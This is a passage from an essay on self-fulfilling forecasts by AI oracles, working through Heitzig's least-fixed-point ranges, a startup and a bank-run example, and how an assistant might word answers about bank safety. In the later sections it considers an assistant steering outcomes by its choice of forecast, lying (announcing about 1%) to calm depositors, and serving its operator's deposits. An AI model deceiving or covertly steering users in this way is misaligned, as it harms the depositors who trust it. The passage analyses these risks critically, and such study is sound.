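Heitzig worries that when several answers would each prove correct, a capable oracle could learn to choose among them in favour of certain outcomes, such as ones that are easy to predict. He doesn't object to the oracle having influence, since people consult oracles in order to act on what they learn. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announced a chance of 10%, 80% or 90%, that would become the true chance, though 80% is unstable because any small error would grow. By picking one of these numbers, the oracle makes a decision about her company that she didn't ask it to make.

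Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities. Readers may act on only part of the answer, as when an optimist who reads "10% to 90%" behaves as if the oracle had said 90%. Heitzig therefore requires that whichever part of the set readers act on, the resulting chance is also in the set. Every value in the set must also be one that could result from readers acting on some part of it, because otherwise "anything from 0% to 100%" would always qualify.

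Several sets can meet these requirements, and the oracle reports the smallest, called the *least fixed point*. One can build it step by step:

1. Start with the chance of success if the oracle refuses to answer. In the startup example this *baseline* is 40%.
2. Add the chance that would follow if the oracle announced 40%, which is about 31%.
3. Keep adding the chances that would follow from announcing any value, or any combination of values, already in the set.

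Any set that meets the requirements must contain these values, so the smallest such set consists of them and any values they approach. Here the values fall to 10% and never reach 80% or 90%, because the baseline is below the 80% tipping point.

The resulting set contains every value from 10% to about 26% and scattered points above that. Heitzig gets a simpler answer by allowing only unbroken ranges, under two conditions. The real chance must never fall or jump as the forecast rises, and announcing a range must never produce a result outside those that the individual numbers in it would produce. The answer then runs from the baseline to the correct forecast that repeated revision from the baseline would reach. If the founder and her investors reacted only to the midpoint of the range, the answer would be 10% to 40%.

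For the bank, the same rule gives a range of 10% to 50%, because revisions that start at 50% end at 10%. Whether this range helps a depositor depends on what she could lose. If insurance covers her whole balance, she can ignore the risk. Suppose another customer would lose £5,000 in a run and would pay £20 to avoid the trouble of moving her money. She should move it if the risk is above 20/5,000, or 0.4%, so she should move it at either end of the range. But a company that would lose £100,000, and would have to spend £30,000 to change banks quickly, should move only if the risk is above 30%. Because 30% falls inside the range, the company can't decide from the range alone.

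Publishing the range also affects the risk. If depositors act on its midpoint, 30%, the real risk becomes 24.6%. If they notice only the top figure, the real risk becomes 47.6%, and if they notice only the bottom one, it becomes 10%. The range is correct in all three cases, but the number of runs among 100 such banks varies from about 10 to 48.

Heitzig also describes a wider range that includes every correct forecast, from 10% to 90% for both the startup and the bank. In his model, the founder reacts to uncertainty by drifting back towards the baseline, so this answer leaves her with about a 41% chance. Bank customers might react more strongly. If they all acted on the top figure, the risk of a run would be 90%, much higher than if the assistant had said nothing.

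Heitzig's rule determines the oracle's answer, but its designers still have to choose between the narrow and the wide version, and someone has to estimate the baseline, which is the risk if the oracle says nothing. If the bank's baseline risk is 59%, the narrow range is 10% to 59%. If it is 61%, the narrow range is 61% to 90%. An assistant could hardly estimate the baseline that precisely during a scare. As Heitzig notes, outcomes can only be used to check the answer that the oracle gave.

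### Steering openly

The assistant could instead announce 10% because that leads to the fewest runs, and tell its users that this is how it chooses. The forecast would be correct, and among 100 banks it would lead to about 80 fewer runs than a forecast of 90%. The range, which favours neither outcome, could leave 48 banks with runs. Holtman similarly says that people who ask an oracle to warn them about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

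Oesterheld and colleagues thought it safer if a system's choice between fixed points didn't serve a goal. The danger is greatest when users don't know what the goal is. Suppose the company that runs the assistant keeps £500 million at the bank. The company would want to calm depositors whether or not the bank was sound, and users couldn't tell whether a reassuring answer was meant to protect them or the company's money.

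Restricting the assistant to correct forecasts would reduce this danger while allowing only a few more bank failures. For this bank, the most effective lie would be to announce a risk of about 1%, which would make the real risk 8.1% instead of 10%. The lie would save about two more banks in 100, but it would understate the risk eightfold.

A policy of choosing the lowest correct forecast can also work when people know about it. A depositor who knows the policy can still believe the 10% forecast, because it is correct as long as the others believe it too. If she learns instead that the assistant understates the risk to keep people calm, she has good reason to ignore its forecasts. Suppose half the depositors ignore them and the risk becomes 30%, halfway between 10% and 50%. The assistant could then no longer truthfully announce 10%.

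For some banks, no reassuring forecast is correct. In the Diamond–Dybvig example, depositors at the weakest bank are better off withdrawing, whatever the others do. If an assistant persuaded some of them to stay, those who left early would benefit at the expense of those who trusted it.

### Rating a source and advising a reader

Ratings of a source should use the unexposed outcome, because a source shouldn't gain or lose trust when an assistant repeats its claims. But a reader may need advice based on the outcome after the claim has spread, because that is the outcome they will experience.

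The bank described earlier has a 2% risk of failure if no rumour spreads and a 30% risk if a million depositors read that it is in danger. A newsletter that published the 2% figure deserves a better rating than one that published 30%. But if the alarm has already reached the million depositors, a customer with uninsured savings faces a 30% risk. An assistant that tells her "2%" because that figure comes from its top-rated source will mislead her.

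The assistant therefore needs to estimate the bank's losses separately from how depositors will react to the rumour and to its own answer. It can use the better newsletter's figures as evidence of the losses, but it should keep its estimate of depositors' reactions out of the newsletter's record. Otherwise the newsletter would lose trust because other people had panicked.

### Wordings for the bank question

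Nobody knows the response function for a real bank well, so an exact forecast of a run would be mostly guesswork. The table compares some statements an assistant could make about a bank that looked sound in its latest accounts. The likely effects are inferences from the evidence on banks and shops, not test results.

| Wording | What the customer learns | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Many people fear that this bank is about to fail." | A rumour exists, but it may be false | She may withdraw because she expects others to |
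| "The rumour is false. Please don't rush to withdraw." | The assistant rejects the rumour but gives no evidence | She may believe it and still worry that others are rushing |
| "I can't discuss whether individual banks are safe." | Nothing | She may take the refusal as a bad sign, or ask a less careful source |
| "The risk of a run is between 10% and 50%." | The risk is uncertain | It depends on which figure she notices |
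| "The risk of a run is 10%." | One of several forecasts that could be correct | She stays calm if she believes it and expects others to |
| "Insurance covers your balance up to the limit, even if the bank fails." | Whether she could lose money | If she is fully insured, she has little reason to withdraw |

A user who asks "Is my bank safe?" is asking about the bank's finances, other customers' behaviour and their own money. An assistant can answer the parts it knows about: "Insurance covers your balance up to the limit, even if the bank fails. Any money above the limit would be at risk. The bank's accounts for 30 June show that it was profitable and had more capital than the regulator requires. The claim that it is closing comes from one anonymous post, and I found nothing to confirm it."

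Depositors can't make any of these statements false by withdrawing their money. The answer is also useful whether or not a run follows, because each customer can use it to work out what she could lose. If the accounts showed heavy losses, the assistant should say so just as plainly.

This answer could still start a run. At Silicon Valley Bank, where 94% of deposits were uninsured, the sentence about money above the limit would have given most large depositors a reason to withdraw their money. But omitting it would protect the bank and harm users who had asked about their own money, and they wouldn't know anything had been left out. The same answer would also be more alarming if it began with the money at risk, so the company should decide on the order of the sentences before any scare, publish its reasons, and use the same order for every bank, including its own.
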